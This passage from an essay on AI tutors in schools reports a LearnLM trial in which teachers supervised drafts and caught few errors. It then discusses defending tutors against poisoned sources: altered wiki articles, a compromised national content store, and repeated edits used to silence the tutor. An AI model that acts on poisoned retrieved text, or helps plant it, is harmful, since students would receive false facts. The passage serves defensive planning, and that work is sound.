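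The 17 tutors sent 2,691 (74.4%) of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered or rewrote the other 926. Most of the changes had little to do with accuracy, and many of the smallest removed an emoji. The most common reason for a change was pace (44.3%), for example when LearnLM kept questioning a student who already had the answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% of changes made a message clearer or fitted it better to the problem, and 19.5% adjusted its tone.

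The team reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor changed to 3, and another contained a stray Chinese word. But the tutors searched for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, and five errors is 0.5% of those. Because the search excluded drafts sent unchanged, the trial doesn't measure how many errors the tutors missed, which a school would need to know before relying on such supervision.

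It also tested ordinary mistakes, not poisoning. The platform gave LearnLM the full question, the student's answer and a prepared explanation of the correct one, and LearnLM didn't search a collection that an outsider could have altered. The tutors were qualified teachers who could check a highest common factor in their heads. A tutor supervising a history chat would have to look up the mill's opening year, and would find the same error if they looked in the poisoned handout. The LearnLM Team says that good results in mathematics are limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature.

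Supervision didn't seem to make the teaching worse. After a supervised LearnLM session, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Tutors most liked being able to help several students at once, but each supervised chat still needed a qualified teacher online during the lesson, which few schools could provide for evening homework.

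### Cost, delay, bias and a single source of trust

The most practical objection to review is the time it takes. A small school may not have 3 hours and 20 minutes a week to read new documents. If ten schools taught the same course and divided the work, each would need 20 minutes a week. They could also review only what a shared publisher had changed since the last edition. Sharing is harder for local history, where perhaps one teacher in the town knows enough to check the facts.

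Restrictions also delay corrections. A seven-day wait meant to keep out false edits can also leave a false year in the tutor for seven days after editors have fixed it. To reduce this harm, a school could have the software stop using a passage as soon as it changes in the approved article, but wait before importing the new wording. The student would get no answer about the mill for a week, which is better than a wrong one. But anyone who can edit the wiki could then stop the tutor from answering questions on a topic by changing the article repeatedly. Only edits by trusted moderators should therefore trigger an immediate removal, as in Carlini and colleagues' plan for late corrections. Staff also need a way to add urgent notices, such as a new submission date, without the wait.

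A curator's own views can also shape the collection. Most of the organisations behind the Content Store are public bodies, so a tutor that used only that source would explain education policy largely in the government's terms. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning by Birhane and colleagues that filters applied without careful attention to context are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". A school could still include publishers that disagree with one another in its allowlist. Publishing the list with a reason for each entry, and letting teachers and students propose additions, would make a one-sided choice easier to see. Somebody still has to choose the sources, as with a textbook, whereas open web search leaves the choice to a search engine and to whoever writes the most pages.

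A short list makes each source on it more important. If an attacker broke into a national store, or an employee there made a mistake, every school that relied on it could receive the same false passage on the same day. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to look for defences that don't depend on a "single root of trust". They suggest a public log of a dataset's contents and hashes, similar to the logs that record website certificates. A compromised store could then not secretly send one school a different version from everyone else's. The log wouldn't reveal a false date sent to every school, although more people would have a chance to notice it.

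A school can limit the damage by keeping its own approved copy and reading the changes before it accepts an update. An alteration at the national store would then have to get past a teacher in each school. The teacher can also check facts that matter in an exam against a book whose publisher doesn't take its text from the national store.
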